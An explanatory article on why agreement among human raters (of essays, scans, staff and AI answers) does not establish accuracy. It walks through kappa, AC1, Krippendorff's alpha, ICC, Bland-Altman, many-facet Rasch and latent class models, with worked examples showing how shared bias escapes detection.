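# Consistency and accuracy in human graders' ratings: how a panel can agree and still be biased

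## What is the difference between raters who agree and raters who are accurate?

Teachers mark essays, radiologists grade scans, supervisors score their staff, and companies that build AI systems pay workers to judge the systems' answers. Since any one person can make a mistake, organisations often give the same item to several people and measure how closely their ratings agree. This check needs only the ratings themselves, but it can't establish whether they are right, because a mistake that everybody makes produces no disagreement.

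Suppose an AI system answers ten factual questions, seven correctly and three wrongly, and three graders separately mark each answer pass or fail. All three pass the seven correct answers and two wrong ones that are fluent and confidently worded. All three fail the remaining wrong answer, which is plain nonsense. The graders therefore agree on all ten answers. Researchers usually prefer a statistic that discounts the agreement graders would reach by chance, such as Cohen's kappa for two raters or Fleiss' kappa for more. These graders have a kappa of 1, which means perfect agreement, while 0 means chance agreement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts values above 0.8 as strong.

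The graders' verdicts match the answer key on eight of the ten answers, but the graders caught only one of the three wrong answers. Anyone who relies on their verdicts will believe that the system got nine questions right when it got seven.

### The terms

A *rater*, or grader, is a person who assigns a score, label or preference to an item. A *panel* is a set of raters whose ratings are combined or compared, such as the three people above. The *reference standard* is the outside value used to check the ratings, such as the answer key in the example or a biopsy result for a scan.

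*Agreement* is the degree to which raters give the same item the same score, and *consistency* is the degree to which they put items in the same order. Raters can be consistent without agreeing. If one teacher gives four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a colleague gives them 3, 4, 5 and 6, the two rank the essays identically but never agree on a score. The first teacher shows more *severity*, a tendency to score lower than other raters or lower than the reference standard. *Accuracy* is closeness to that standard. If the correct scores are 3, 4, 5 and 6, the colleague is perfectly accurate and the first teacher scores every essay one point too low, but nobody could tell this from the two teachers' scores alone.

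*Reliability* is the share of the variation in ratings that would recur if the raters graded the same work again. A panel that re-marks a pile of essays a month later and gives nearly the same scores has high reliability, even if it rewarded neat handwriting both times. *Validity* is whether the ratings measure the quality they are meant to measure. If the panel was supposed to judge the essays' arguments but rewarded handwriting instead, its ratings lack validity.

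*Shared bias* is systematic error in the same direction by all or most of a panel. It can be *constant*, as when the panel scores every essay half a point too high. This doesn't change the order of the essays, so a school can still give a prize to the best one, but a school with a fixed pass mark will pass some weak candidates. Shared bias can also be *item-specific*, as when the panel overrates confident wrong answers, as happened with the ten answers above. Item-specific bias can change the order, and it can be invisible in the overall average. If a panel scores confident answers a point too high and an equal number of hesitant answers a point too low, the errors cancel out in the mean even though every rating is wrong.

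### Errors that average out and errors that do not

The usual reason for hiring several raters is that their errors cancel. Whether they do depends on the kind of error, as Monroe (1923), in *The Constant and Variable Errors of Educational Measurements*, explained for school tests a century ago. Monroe, who directed educational research at the University of Illinois, wrote each score as a sum:

obtained score = true score + constant error + variable error

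He illustrates variable (random) error with a group of people guessing the length of a table. Some guess too long and some too short, but if they guess independently, their average comes close to the true length. His example of constant (systematic) error is a grocer whose bushel measure has a false bottom. Every customer gets less than a full bushel, and measuring out more bushels does not reduce the average error.

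The random error in a panel's average score shrinks with the square root of the number of raters. If one rater's random error is typically one point, the average of four raters is typically off by half a point, and the average of a hundred by a tenth of a point. But if every rater also scores half a point too high, averaging doesn't reduce that error. With a hundred raters it is still half a point, five times the size of the remaining random error.

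Larger panels produce more reliable scores. Monroe cites reliability coefficients of 0.69 to 0.84 for English compositions when the score was the median of eight independent ratings, and he estimated that the coefficient for a single judge would have been only about 0.40. But he also pointed out that a constant error does not change the reliability coefficient, so the coefficients would have been the same if all eight judges had been too generous by the same amount.

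A constant error is also hard to measure, even once someone suspects it. In one of Monroe's investigations, two people independently rated 86 compositions on the same scale, and their averages differed by 6.7 points. At least one of them must have rated systematically too high or too low, but the ratings alone could not show which. Some scorers in the same investigation rated higher than their partner on one set of papers and lower on another, so even a "constant" error may depend on the papers being rated. Monroe concluded that one cannot determine the exact size of such an error without assuming some basis for comparison.

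### Two frames of reference

That basis can come from inside the panel or from outside it. In *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, Myford and Wolfe (2009) studied how raters' behaviour changed as they scored an American school-leavers' literature examination, and drew a distinction that rating specialists now use widely. In an *internal* frame of reference, the researcher asks how far a rater's scores "agree with the ratings that other raters assign", and in an *external* frame, how far they "agree with scores on an external criterion".

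Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, an editorial introducing a set of papers on statistical models of rating, spells out what can fill each role. The "other ratings" may come from individual colleagues, from the average of a group, or from an automated scoring program. The external criterion is most often a set of benchmark ratings that experts have settled by consensus for a range of typical performances, and that researchers assume to be valid. (Experts can be wrong too, which is a problem for later.)

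The same rater can look best in one frame and worst in the other. In the ten-answer case, a fourth grader who passed the seven correct answers and failed all three wrong ones would be the only grader with no mistakes, which makes her the best of the four in the external frame. But she would disagree with each colleague on two of the ten answers, while the colleagues never disagree among themselves. She would therefore rank last in the internal frame, and a manager who retrains or drops outliers would start with her.

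Eckes observes that people usually take high agreement to mean that raters share a view of the work and the scale, and will therefore rate accurately. He calls this assumption questionable, partly because "high consensus and high consistency may be associated with low accuracy" (by consensus he means agreement). More elaborate statistics do not solve this problem. His internal frame includes kappa and simple correlations, but also many-facet Rasch measurement, a family of models that can estimate each rater's severity alongside each candidate's ability. An examination board can use such a model to correct for differences between harsh and lenient raters and still not learn that the whole panel is too lenient. Of the seven papers Eckes was introducing, four worked in the internal frame, two worked in the external frame, and one presented software.

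Internal checks are still useful, since most examination boards cannot afford expert scores for everything. Wind's *Evaluating the quality of ratings in writing assessment* compared agreement indices and Rasch fit statistics with direct measures of accuracy based on an expert committee's scores, and found that they gave comparable information about raters. We would expect this result when the panel as a whole scores close to the experts, because a rater who departs from the panel then also departs from the experts' standard. The result is less reassuring when the whole panel departs from that standard.

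Davis (2014) separately measured raters' agreement with each other and their accuracy against reference scores in a study of people scoring spoken examination answers. In the first session, the raters could listen to example responses but had not been trained or shown the scoring rubric. Their severity and internal consistency already met the usual standard for operational language tests, so raters can evidently become consistent before they have read the definition of what they are scoring.

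### How researchers came to separate the two

Early researchers mostly had only the panel's own ratings from which to judge accuracy. James McKeen Cattell had ten judges rank American astronomers for *A Statistical Study of American Men of Science*, published in 1906. The astronomer in second place had an average rank of 3.5, and from the scatter of the judges' rankings Cattell calculated even odds that this grade was "correct within one half of a unit". Strictly, the scatter shows how much the average would change with other judges of the same sort. At about the same time, Wells had twenty graders rank ten American authors for *A Statistical Study of Literary Merit*. He stated the missing condition, that the measurements that vary least are the most accurate only "in the absence of constant error", and suspected that it was not always met. The ranks for the poet William Cullen Bryant fell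 into two clumps, and one suggestion was that graders from New England had favoured him. Thorndike (1920), in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, then described an error that looked common to raters in general. People who rated employees of two large corporations on qualities such as intelligence, industry and technical skill gave each man much the same mark for everything, apparently because a general impression influenced each separate judgement, which psychologists call the halo effect.

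Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed more than twenty articles from three psychology journals and found that researchers used the same terms for different rating errors. Leniency alone was calculated in three ways. The most popular was to check whether the average rating lay above the middle of the scale, but by that measure judges who correctly rated a group of weight lifters as strong would count as lenient. Another was to test whether raters' averages differed, but Saal and colleagues noted that all the raters might be using high values whatever the test showed. They explained that agreement had become a criterion of quality because people generally collect ratings when no objective measure exists, so there is seldom anything else to check the ratings against. They also cited Buckner's 1959 report that high agreement need not go with valid ratings, and Wherry's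 1952 argument that apparent reliability "may be due to bias rather than true score". Perhaps the most telling evidence in the review is a 1975 experiment by Borman, whose data suggested that training raters to avoid the halo effect made their ratings more accurate but lowered their agreement.

Saal and colleagues proposed clearer definitions and a single statistical analysis as a remedy, but their approach still used only the ratings. In *Evaluating Rater Accuracy in Performance Assessments*, Engelhard (1996) measured accuracy directly, against an external standard. He defined it as the match between a working rater's scores and those of an expert panel on benchmark papers, and applied a model built on that definition to 20 raters and 373 papers from the 1993 field test of Georgia's high school graduation writing test. The raters differed in accuracy by more than chance would explain. Some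 papers were also easier to rate accurately than others, and a small example showed that the ranking of raters by accuracy could change with the choice of benchmark papers.

### The same confusion in work on AI

Developers of AI systems use human ratings to train and test the systems, and call this work annotation. Many still judge its quality by how much the annotators agree. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on a review of 132 publications on annotation quality, dating from 1972 to 2026, and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. It accepts agreement as one indicator of reliability but argues that treating it as evidence of validity is a mistake, because annotators may all misread the concept in the same way, share a faulty assumption about it, or resolve an ambiguous instruction identically.

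The interviews with ten North American researchers suggest that people rely on agreement even when they know its limits. Seven of the ten calculated agreement between annotators, and four compared annotations with "gold labels", reference labels that usually come from experts. Four said that high agreement does not guarantee correct labels. Teams pursued it anyway, often because they felt that reviewers and other outsiders would not accept their data without it. There is also a practical reason, which Saal and colleagues had given for ratings in general: if the true label were available for every item, nobody would need annotators. The sample was small and recruited partly through personal contacts, so it cannot show how common these habits are in commercial AI laboratories, and Harvey and colleagues present the interviews only as a supplement to the literature.

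*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing agreement statistics for language data, opens with the claim that the consistency of human judgments "determines the validity of datasets and evaluations", though it also sensibly warns about raw agreement and about discarding legitimate differences of opinion. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) describes agreement as a help in deciding "whether labels are trustworthy". This is fair in a weak sense, since raters who contradict each other on a factual question cannot all be right. But it is a mistake to conclude that raters who agree must be right.

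Confusing agreement with accuracy matters more once the ratings become a standard for something else. According to Jin and Eckes (2022), developers of automated essay scoring treat human ratings as the "gold standard" for the accuracy of their programs. Harvey and colleagues describe a similar practice in annotation teams, which use the majority label for each item, called a "silver label", in place of the truth. In the example of the ten answers, the majority labels mark nine as correct, including the two confident wrong ones. A new grader, human or machine, who rightly fails those two will score eight out of ten for accuracy, while one who repeats the panel's mistakes will score ten.

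## Which errors do agreement statistics detect, and which do they miss?

Agreement statistics are good at detecting errors by individual graders. A grader who marks without reading lowers most of these statistics, and some can identify a grader who is more severe than the others. But they all compare ratings only with other ratings, so an error that the whole panel makes either drops out of the calculation or is counted as a real difference between items.

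The earlier example of two teachers shows how the main statistics work. One teacher scored four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other scored the same essays 3, 4, 5 and 6.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest statistic is percent agreement:

percent agreement = 100 × (items with identical scores) / (items that both raters scored)

The two teachers' percent agreement is zero. *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability* (Stemler, 2004) gives 70% as a typical minimum in the literature. Either a severe rater or a careless one can push agreement below that level, and the percentage doesn't show which is responsible.

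Percent agreement can also miss a careless grader. Suppose 90 of 100 AI answers are correct. One grader marks every answer correctly, and another passes all 100 without reading them. The two graders agree on 90% of the answers.

Cohen's kappa deals with this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed proportion of agreement, and p_e is the proportion expected if each rater assigned labels at their usual rates without looking at the items. The careful grader passes 90% of the answers and the careless one passes 100%, so p_e is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is zero.

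Stemler gives an example in which two judges scored 80 people as 0 or 1 and agreed on 77 of them, or 96%. But 76 of those 77 matches were zeros. Of the four people who got a 1 from at least one judge, only one got a 1 from both. Kappa for these figures is 0.38, which is a fairer summary of how well the judges could identify the rare cases.

Kappa does not detect errors that graders share, though. If both graders pass the same wrong answer, their match raises the observed agreement, p_o, just as a correct match would. This is why kappa is perfect in the report's first example.

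### How two coefficients can conflict on the same data

Kappa is one of several coefficients that correct for chance agreement, and they can give very different results for the same ratings. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge individual criticisms from peer reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For some papers, two scientists independently judged the same criticisms, including 568 written by human reviewers. The two agreed on whether a criticism was correct 84.7% of the time. Kappa was only 0.12, conventionally labelled "slight" agreement, while Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance, was 0.81, or "almost perfect".

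The two coefficients use the same formula but estimate p_e differently. If q is the average share of criticisms that the scientists marked as correct, and both scientists used that label about equally often, then:

- kappa: p_e = q² + (1 − q)²
- AC1: p_e = 2q(1 − q)

The published figures imply that q was about 0.904, which makes chance agreement 0.83 under kappa and 0.17 under AC1. The observed agreement of 0.847 is barely above 0.83 but far above 0.17.

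Kappa and AC1 make different assumptions about guessing. Kappa calculates chance agreement as if raters labelled every item at random at their usual rates, so raters who each call nine in ten criticisms correct would agree on most items by chance. AC1 assumes that raters guess only on hard items, and that few items are hard when one label is much more common than the others.

Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to the lopsided labels, a known problem with kappa, and use AC1 as their main coefficient. That is reasonable if the question is how often two scientists give the same verdict. But the low kappa also reflects how rarely the two scientists objected to the same criticism. Working back to the underlying counts shows that both marked 470 of the 568 criticisms as correct and only 11 as incorrect, and they disagreed about the other 87. At least one scientist therefore objected to 98 criticisms,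 but both objected to only 11. Random labelling at the same rates would have produced about five shared objections.

For criticisms written by AI reviewers, agreement was 87.6% and AC1 was 0.84, both close to the figures for human reviewers, but kappa was higher, at 0.47. By the same arithmetic, both scientists marked 25 of these criticisms as incorrect and split on 42. They were much better at agreeing on which AI criticisms were wrong than on which human ones were, and only kappa reflected this clearly.

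AC1 can also be high when one rater is careless. The grader who passed all 100 answers without reading them has a kappa of zero with the careful colleague, but an AC1 of 0.89. Anyone who relies on a panel to catch rare bad answers would do better to count how often the raters agree on the bad ones. Even that count doesn't show whether the 470 criticisms that both scientists accepted were correct.

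Other coefficients conflict too. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018), in *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients*, applied up to 20 coefficients to each of four data sets. For an artificial data set in which four raters scored the credibility of 20 videotaped testimonies, the results ranged from 0.04 to 0.92. They point out that the coefficients are based on different ideas of reliability, so there is little reason to expect them all to give the same value.

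### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Percent agreement and ordinary kappa treat a difference of one point like a difference of five. For scores on a scale, it usually makes more sense to measure how far apart the ratings are. Krippendorff's alpha does this by comparing two amounts of disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the data set. For numerical scores, the disagreement between two ratings is the square of their difference. For plain categories, it is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. The two teachers always differ by one point, so D_o is 1, and D_e is about 3.43, which gives an alpha of 0.71. Alpha also works with any number of raters and, as Ten Hove and colleagues note, uses every available pair of ratings when some are missing. This is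 useful because few organisations can pay every rater to rate every item.

A careless rater and a severe rater both increase D_o and so lower alpha, which again doesn't distinguish between them. The intraclass correlation (ICC) can, because it comes in two forms. Both start from a model that *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* sets out, in which each rating is the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the item, an effect of the rater and a remaining error. If V stands for variance, the two forms for a single rater are:

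- consistency ICC = V(item) / [V(item) + V(error)]
- absolute-agreement ICC = V(item) / [V(item) + V(rater) + V(error)]

A careless rater adds to V(error), which lowers both the consistency and the absolute-agreement ICC, while a severe rater adds to V(rater), which lowers only the absolute-agreement ICC because the consistency form leaves it out. The two teachers have a consistency ICC of 1 and an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.77, and their one-point difference in severity accounts for the entire gap.

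According to *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, the consistency form of the ICC is enough for a ranking, but a fixed cut-off requires absolute agreement. The paper also notes that Cronbach's alpha, a popular coefficient unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha, is the consistency ICC for the average of several raters, so it ignores differences in how severely the raters grade.

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both the consistency and absolute-agreement ICCs, along with a simpler one that has no separate rater effect. A consistency ICC above the absolute-agreement ICC is a sign of bias, and near equality of all three, they write, "indicates the absence of bias (systematic error)". This comparison detects only bias between raters, not a bias that all of them share. In *A reliability and validity study of the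 Palliative Performance Scale*, one group's ratings had a consistency ICC of 0.960 and an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.959. The raters differed little in severity, but adding ten points to every rating would leave both ICCs unchanged.

### The Bland-Altman mean difference

A coefficient between 0 and 1 doesn't tell anyone how many points a rater is off by. The Bland-Altman method, common in medicine, expresses the difference in the units of the scale. For two raters who score n items, the mean difference is:

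mean difference = sum of (rater 1's score − rater 2's score) / n

Researchers usually add limits of agreement, which are the mean difference plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the individual differences. The two teachers' scores differ by −1 every time, so the mean difference and both limits are −1. With a careless rater, random errors in both directions may leave the mean difference near zero, but the limits will be wide.

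If both teachers are two points too generous, the two points cancel when one teacher's scores are subtracted from the other's. The method can reveal a shared bias only if an outside standard replaces one rater. *A novel software for method comparison* gives an example, using the software to compare fetal weights estimated by standard formulas with the babies' weights at birth. The mean difference then estimates the error of the formulas.

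With more than two raters, researchers sometimes use the panel's average in place of the standard. *Intra- and inter-rater reliability of medial elbow joint space width* did this with seven people who measured a gap in the elbow joint on ultrasound images. The absolute-agreement ICC was 0.872. The raters' individual biases ranged from −0.28 to +0.38 millimetres, so the analysis found systematic differences between them. But each bias is a distance from the group's own mean, so the seven biases must add up to zero. The table of biases would look the same if everyone had measured the gap half a millimetre too wide.

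### Rater severity in the many-facet Rasch model

Averages can mislead when raters score different people. A rater with a low average may be severe or may simply have received weak essays. The many-facet Rasch model can separate these explanations. For candidate n, scoring criterion i, rater j and score k, it says:

ln(probability of score k / probability of score k − 1) = A_n − D_i − S_j − F_k

A is the candidate's ability, D the difficulty of the criterion, S the rater's severity, and F the difficulty of moving from score k − 1 to score k. The unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds. One extra logit of severity cuts a candidate's odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring scores to a little over a third of what they were.

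In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Eckes demonstrated the model on a German examination for foreign students. Eighteen trained raters scored essays by 307 candidates. Each essay had two raters, and one rater also scored two essays from each of the other 17 raters' sets, which linked all the ratings. Severity ranged from −2.24 to 2.40 logits, so on a scale from 2 to 5, an average candidate could expect about 3.00 from the most severe rater and 4.23 from the most lenient. The model can adjust scores for these differences. One candidate's average score of 4.33 would have earned the second-highest level, but the adjusted score of 4.84, an estimate of what a rater of average severity would have given, earned the highest.

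The analysis also showed that agreement between two raters can be misleading. Raters 13 and 16 gave identical final levels to 60% of the essays they shared, the second-highest rate among the 14 pairs compared, and their scores had the highest correlation, at 0.84. They were also the two most severe raters on the panel. Eckes calls this the agreement–accuracy paradox and concludes that the pair strongly underestimated their candidates "as compared to the other raters". That comparison is only with the other sixteen raters, so if those sixteen were too lenient, Raters 13 and 16 may have been the accurate ones.

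The model cannot settle this, because only the difference between ability and severity affects the scores. Add one logit to every candidate's ability and one to every rater's severity, and all the predicted probabilities stay the same:

(A_n + 1) − (S_j + 1) = A_n − S_j

A lenient panel marking weak candidates produces the same data as a neutral panel marking stronger ones. The analyst has to choose a zero point for severity, usually the panel's average. A uniformly lenient panel then appears neutral, and its candidates appear more able than they are. A footnote in the Council of Europe chapter acknowledges this and says that anyone who suspects the whole group of bias needs benchmark ratings or another way to anchor its severity.

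The model has separate fit statistics for careless raters. The analyst takes the gap between each observed rating and the model's prediction, divides it by its expected spread, and squares the result. A rater's *outfit* is the plain average of these squares, and *infit* is a version that gives less weight to isolated surprises. Both should be near 1. Higher values point to an erratic rater, and common upper limits are 1.3 and 1.5. In the German data, Raters 15 and 18 had infit values of 1.39 and 1.30, which Eckes describes as somewhat heightened misfit.

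Fit values well below 1 can also be a warning. Winsteps' *Rater misbehavior*, from the manual for the widely used program Facets, lists six faults and ways to find them. One is "playing it safe", in which a rater tries to match colleagues instead of judging independently. Such a rater tends to have low fit values and high agreement, so a manager who looked only at agreement would probably be pleased with the rater's work. All six are faults of individual raters.

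Facets offers one check on the panel as a whole, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement the model predicts for independent raters. In an example in Winsteps' *Table 7 Agreement Statistics*, raters gave identical scores 29.5% of the time when the model predicted 21.6%. The manual treats such an excess as evidence that the raters aren't independent, and recommends increasing all the standard errors, in this case by about 17%.

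This check could pick up some shared errors. If every rater overrates the grammar of one essay but not its content, their grammar scores will match more often than the model predicts. But the same excess agreement will appear if the grammar really is unusually good for that candidate. And if the panel overrates everything about the essay, perhaps because the handwriting is neat, the model estimates a higher ability and no excess agreement appears.

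### Why shared errors escape

The same pattern keeps recurring because of the way errors enter the ratings. Suppose that rater j's score for item i is

x_ij = T_i + b + G_i + e_ij

T is the true value of the item, b is the constant shared bias, and G is the item-specific shared bias, which averages to zero. The individual error e is one rater's error on one item. It also averages to zero, and it includes both random slips and personal taste. Some models separate these two sources. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, for example, includes a term for how a particular physician departs from the others on a particular patient. To keep the algebra short, this model assumes that all raters are equally severe.

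Take two raters' scores for the same item and subtract one from the other:

x_i1 − x_i2 = e_i1 − e_i2

The true value, b and G all cancel. If the raters differed in severity, that difference would remain, so comparisons of this kind can identify a severe rater. The Bland-Altman mean difference and the D_o in Krippendorff's alpha consist entirely of such comparisons, so neither form of shared bias can affect them.

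Now take one rater's scores for two different items:

x_1j − x_2j = (T_1 − T_2) + (G_1 − G_2) + (e_1j − e_2j)

Again b cancels, but G remains in the same position as T, so no analysis of the ratings can separate the two. If every grader gives an essay an extra point for neat handwriting, the data look as if the essay were one point better.

This affects the ICC directly. Its V(item) is supposed to represent real differences between items, but what it contains is the variance of T + G. If T and G are independent, the single-rater ICC is

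ICC = [V(T) + V(G)] / [V(T) + V(G) + V(e)]

A reliability coefficient divides the variation attributed to real differences between the graded works by the total variation in ratings. If raters share a preference for something irrelevant, its effect is counted as a real difference, so the more strongly they share it, the more reliable they seem.

### A worked example

Suppose the true values have a variance of 1, and the item-specific shared bias G and the individual error e each have a variance of 0.5. All three are independent. The panel also scores everything half a point too high, so b = 0.5. The ICC for one rater is then 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. Without G, it would be only 1 / 1.5 = 0.67.

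Averaging k raters divides the variance of the individual errors by k but doesn't change G. For the mean of five raters, the ICC is 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.1) = 0.94. According to the guidelines that *Scoring reading parameters* follows, an ICC above 0.9 is "excellent agreement".

The mean of five raters correlates only 0.79 with the true values, though. In standard test theory, the correlation between a score and the "true score" is the square root of the reliability, which here would be 0.97. The two figures differ because the theory defines the "true score" as the average of endlessly repeated ratings, which includes any error that raters of this kind always make.

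The typical size of the error can be expressed as the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the panel's mean rating and the true value:

mean squared error = b² + V(G) + V(e)/k = 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5/k

| Raters | ICC of their mean | Correlation with the truth | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.82 | 0.755 |

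Adding raters never brings the mean squared error below 0.75. Going from one rater to five is worth the money, since it removes almost a third of the error. Adding another 95 raters reduces the mean squared error by a further 0.095, while the ICC rises to nearly 1.

A second panel might have no shared bias but rate items whose true values average half a point higher and have a variance of 1.5 instead of 1. If its individual errors are the same as before, its ratings have the same mean, variance and correlations between raters as the first panel's. If all the components are also normally distributed, no statistic computed from the ratings alone can distinguish the two panels. But the mean squared error for five raters is 0.10 in the unbiased panel and 0.85 in the biased one. Telling which panel is which requires outside information or an extra assumption about how the raters' errors are related.

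Real studies show the same rise in reliability from averaging ratings. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, which had people judge recordings of emotional speech, reports an ICC of 0.751 for one rater and 0.99 for the average. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, raters' accuracy scores for AI answers to patients' questions had an ICC of 0.250 for one rater and 0.500 for the mean of three. The averaging formula predicts that increase whether or not the mean score is close to the medical facts.

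### Two limits of the model

Shared bias can also lower reliability. The ICC formula above assumes that G is independent of T, but a panel that overrates confident wrong answers gives extra points to items with low true values, which makes good and bad items look more alike. In the worked example, a covariance of −0.25 between T and G would exactly offset the increase from shared bias, and a stronger negative relation would push the ICC below 0.67. A drop in the ICC would not reveal the bias either, because items that really were similar in quality would also lower it.

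The constant bias also cancels exactly only if it doesn't push ratings past the end of the scale. On a five-point scale, a very generous panel can't go above five, so its ratings bunch together at the top. This tends to raise percent agreement and lower kappa and the ICC. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* discusses staff ratings in nursing homes on which independent raters agreed well but clustered at the lenient end, and suggests that they may have shared a bias. The clustering is a reason to suspect bias, but it would also occur if the nurses were all excellent.

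Low agreement doesn't rule out shared bias either. In *Med-Diet*, an evaluation of an AI system that gives dietary advice, physicians and nutritionists agreed poorly about the quality of the advice. *Med-Diet* attributes this to random disagreement and argues that it makes differences between AI models harder to detect but doesn't favour any one model. That is true of random error, but the ICC can't show that random error is the only kind present. If the individual-error variance in the worked example were 4.5 instead of 0.5, the single-rater ICC would drop to 0.25, but the shared part of the mean squared error would still be 0.75. Experts who disagree about almost everything may still all prefer longer plans, which would favour whichever model writes them.

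The table shows how each of the four kinds of error typically affects each statistic, for scales with enough room at the top and bottom.

| Statistic | One careless rater | One severe rater | Whole panel too generous by the same amount | Whole panel wrong about particular items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Usually falls, but can stay high if most items belong to one category | Falls | No sign | No sign |
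| Cohen's kappa | Falls | Falls | No sign | No sign |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Falls | Falls | No change | Rises if the bias is unrelated to true quality |
| Consistency ICC | Falls | No change | No change | Rises if the bias is unrelated to true quality |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | Falls | Falls | No change | Rises if the bias is unrelated to true quality |
| Bland-Altman mean difference | May stay near zero, but the limits widen | Gives the size of the gap between two raters | Cancels out | Cancels out |
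| Many-facet Rasch model | Infit and outfit rise above 1 | Severity is above the panel's average | Looks like higher ability in all candidates | Looks like higher or lower ability in some candidates, sometimes with excess agreement |

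## When can accuracy be inferred from agreement?

Ratings can sometimes distinguish an accurate panel from a biased one, but only when combined with an assumption about the raters' errors. The usual assumption is *conditional independence*, which means that, given an item's true value, knowing one rater's error doesn't help predict another's. Under this assumption, if an AI system's answer is wrong and one grader misses the mistake, her colleague is no more likely to miss it than if she had caught it.

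On a yes-or-no task, this assumption makes it possible to calculate accuracy from agreement. Suppose two raters are each right with probability p on every item. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

and, solving for p,

p = [1 ± √(2 × agreement − 1)] / 2

If the two raters agree on 82% of the items, p, the probability that each rater is right, is either 0.9 or 0.1. Two raters who are right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%. Two raters who are wrong 90% of the time would agree just as often, so concluding that p is 0.9 also requires assuming that raters do better than chance.

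In this best case, agreement is strong evidence of accuracy. When two raters give the same verdict, they are right 98.8% of the time (0.81 / 0.82), and the majority verdict of three such raters is right 97.2% of the time. The raters' errors mostly fall on different items, so when one is wrong, the other two usually outvote that rater.

### Raters of unequal skill

Real raters differ in skill, but three of them are enough to estimate each one's accuracy. If each rater is equally accurate whichever answer is true, then for any two raters

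2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 86% of items, Ann and Cat on 68%, and Ben and Cat on 66%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.72, 0.36 and 0.32. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives 0.81, which is the square of 2p − 1, where p is Ann's accuracy, so Ann is right 95% of the time. The same steps, which don't require an answer key, give 90% for Ben and 70% for Cat.

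*Latent class models* generalise this idea. They treat the true answer as a hidden category and estimate it together with the raters' error rates. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the best-known version for patient records. It allows any number of categories and estimates separate error rates for each observer. The calculation starts with provisional labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates how often each rater departs from them. It then uses those error rates to update the probability of each label for each item, giving better raters more weight. These two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. People now use the model well outside medicine. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which introduces a software package for it, mentions astronomical images and bioinformatics.

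Whether a model of this kind has enough data depends on the number of raters. On a yes-or-no task, each rater has two error rates, one for each true answer, and the share of items whose true answer is yes is also unknown. With three raters, there are seven unknowns. Their ratings can form eight patterns, which supply seven independent proportions, just enough for the model. Two raters supply only three proportions for five unknowns. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two raters can be enough if they judge two groups of items with different shares of true yeses and make errors at the same rates in both. There are then six proportions for six unknowns.

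*When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes an application of the Hui-Walter model to criminal trials, where no one knows for certain which defendants were guilty. The data covered 411 American burglary and car-theft trials from the 1950s in which both the judge and the jury gave a verdict. The model estimated that juries acquitted 19.2% of guilty defendants and judges 1.2%. It also estimated that judges convicted no innocent defendants, but the standard error was 40 percentage points, which makes that estimate almost uninformative. Even when a model has enough observed proportions to estimate its unknowns, it may need far more data than anyone has.

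### Using fallible experts to judge a better system

When developers score an automated classifier against experts' labels, they mark it wrong whenever it correctly labels an item the experts got wrong, as in the earlier example of the ten answers. In *Estimating the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings*, Lehner (2015) proposed a method that avoids this problem by first estimating the experts' accuracy.

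With N categories, the formula for agreement becomes

agreement = p² + (1 − p)² / (N − 1)

The last term shrinks as categories are added, because raters who are wrong often pick different wrong answers. In Lehner's illustration, four raters sort ten items into four categories, and only 20 of the 60 pairs of ratings match. Kappa is 0.11, far below the usual threshold of 0.7, but the formula still gives an estimated rater accuracy of 50%. Lehner then estimates how common each category is and applies Bayes' rule to each item. For an item that three raters put in category C and one in D, the estimated probability of C is 86%. Lehner next groups the items by how certain the most probable label is, counts how often the system chose that label, and corrects for the chance that the label is wrong. The system's estimated accuracy is 73%, well above the raters' 50%.

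Ten items are only enough for a demonstration, so Lehner tested the method in simulations with five categories and three raters who were each right 60% of the time. The raters' kappa averaged only 0.25, but with 5,000 items the estimates clustered tightly around the system's true accuracy, even when the system was right 90% of the time. With 200 items, the estimates were consistently within ten percentage points of the true accuracy. Ratings with low agreement can therefore still be useful if the errors are independent and there are enough items. With 50 items and raters who were right only 40% of the time, the estimates had little relation to the true accuracy.

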